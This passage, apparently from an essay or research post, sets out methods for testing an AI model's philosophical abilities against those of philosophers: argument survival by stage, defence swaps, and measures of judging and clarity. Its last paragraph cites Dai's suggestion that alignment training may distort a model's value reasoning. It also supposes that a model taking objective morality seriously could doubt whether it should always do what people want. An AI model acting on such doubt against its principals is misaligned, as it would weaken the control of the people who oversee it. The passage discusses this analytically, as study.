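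The final score of 2 to 4 does not show at which stages the model did worse than the philosophers. It did about as well as they did at the first stage and at the validity check. It did worse in the search, where 40% of its arguments survived compared with 57% of theirs, and under objection, where 40% survived compared with 62%. If these differences were real, the model's weaknesses would be novelty and defence, and better prose would not help. With so few arguments, though, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so a real test would need several hundred arguments.

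The defence stage tests the defender as well as the argument. To separate the two, researchers could ask philosophers to defend some of the model's arguments and ask the model to defend some of theirs. If eight of the model's ten arguments survived when philosophers defended them, the model would be better at finding arguments than at defending them. A second group would have to check the transcripts, in case the philosophers had rescued bad arguments with ideas of their own.

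The stages also make it harder to find out whether the skills are separate, because an argument that fails the search never gets an insight score, although it may be very insightful. Steup's distinction, for example, would be rejected at the first stage because specialists already know it. Rejecting old arguments is sensible if the aim is only to find new insights, but testing whether novelty and insight go together would require scoring all 100 arguments at every stage, or at least a random sample of the rejected ones.

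The same batch can supply scores for the other skills:

- **Judging.** Before the test begins, the model picks the five best of its own 50 arguments. If it had picked at random, its chance of including both of the eventual winners would be (5 × 4) ÷ (50 × 49), or about 0.8%, so picking both would be good evidence of judgement.
- **Knowing the literature.** The model names the closest earlier source for every argument, without internet access, and researchers compare its answers with what the searchers found.
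- **Writing clearly.** Students read each argument and state its conclusion and main premise. The score is the share who get both right.

Repeating the test with 20 models would give enough scores to estimate correlations, but only imprecisely. If the measured correlation between producing and judging were 0.4, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. Many of the models would also come from the same few companies and share training methods, so they would provide less evidence than 20 independent cases.

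A model may score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai suggests that training models to serve human intentions could suppress or distort their reasoning about values. A model that took seriously the possibility that morality is objective would have some reason to doubt that it should always do what people want, and training might discourage it from pursuing that doubt. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing topics. If a model produced new arguments about causation at the same rate as the philosophers but only platitudes about what an AI ought to value, its training would be a more likely explanation than a general lack of originality.
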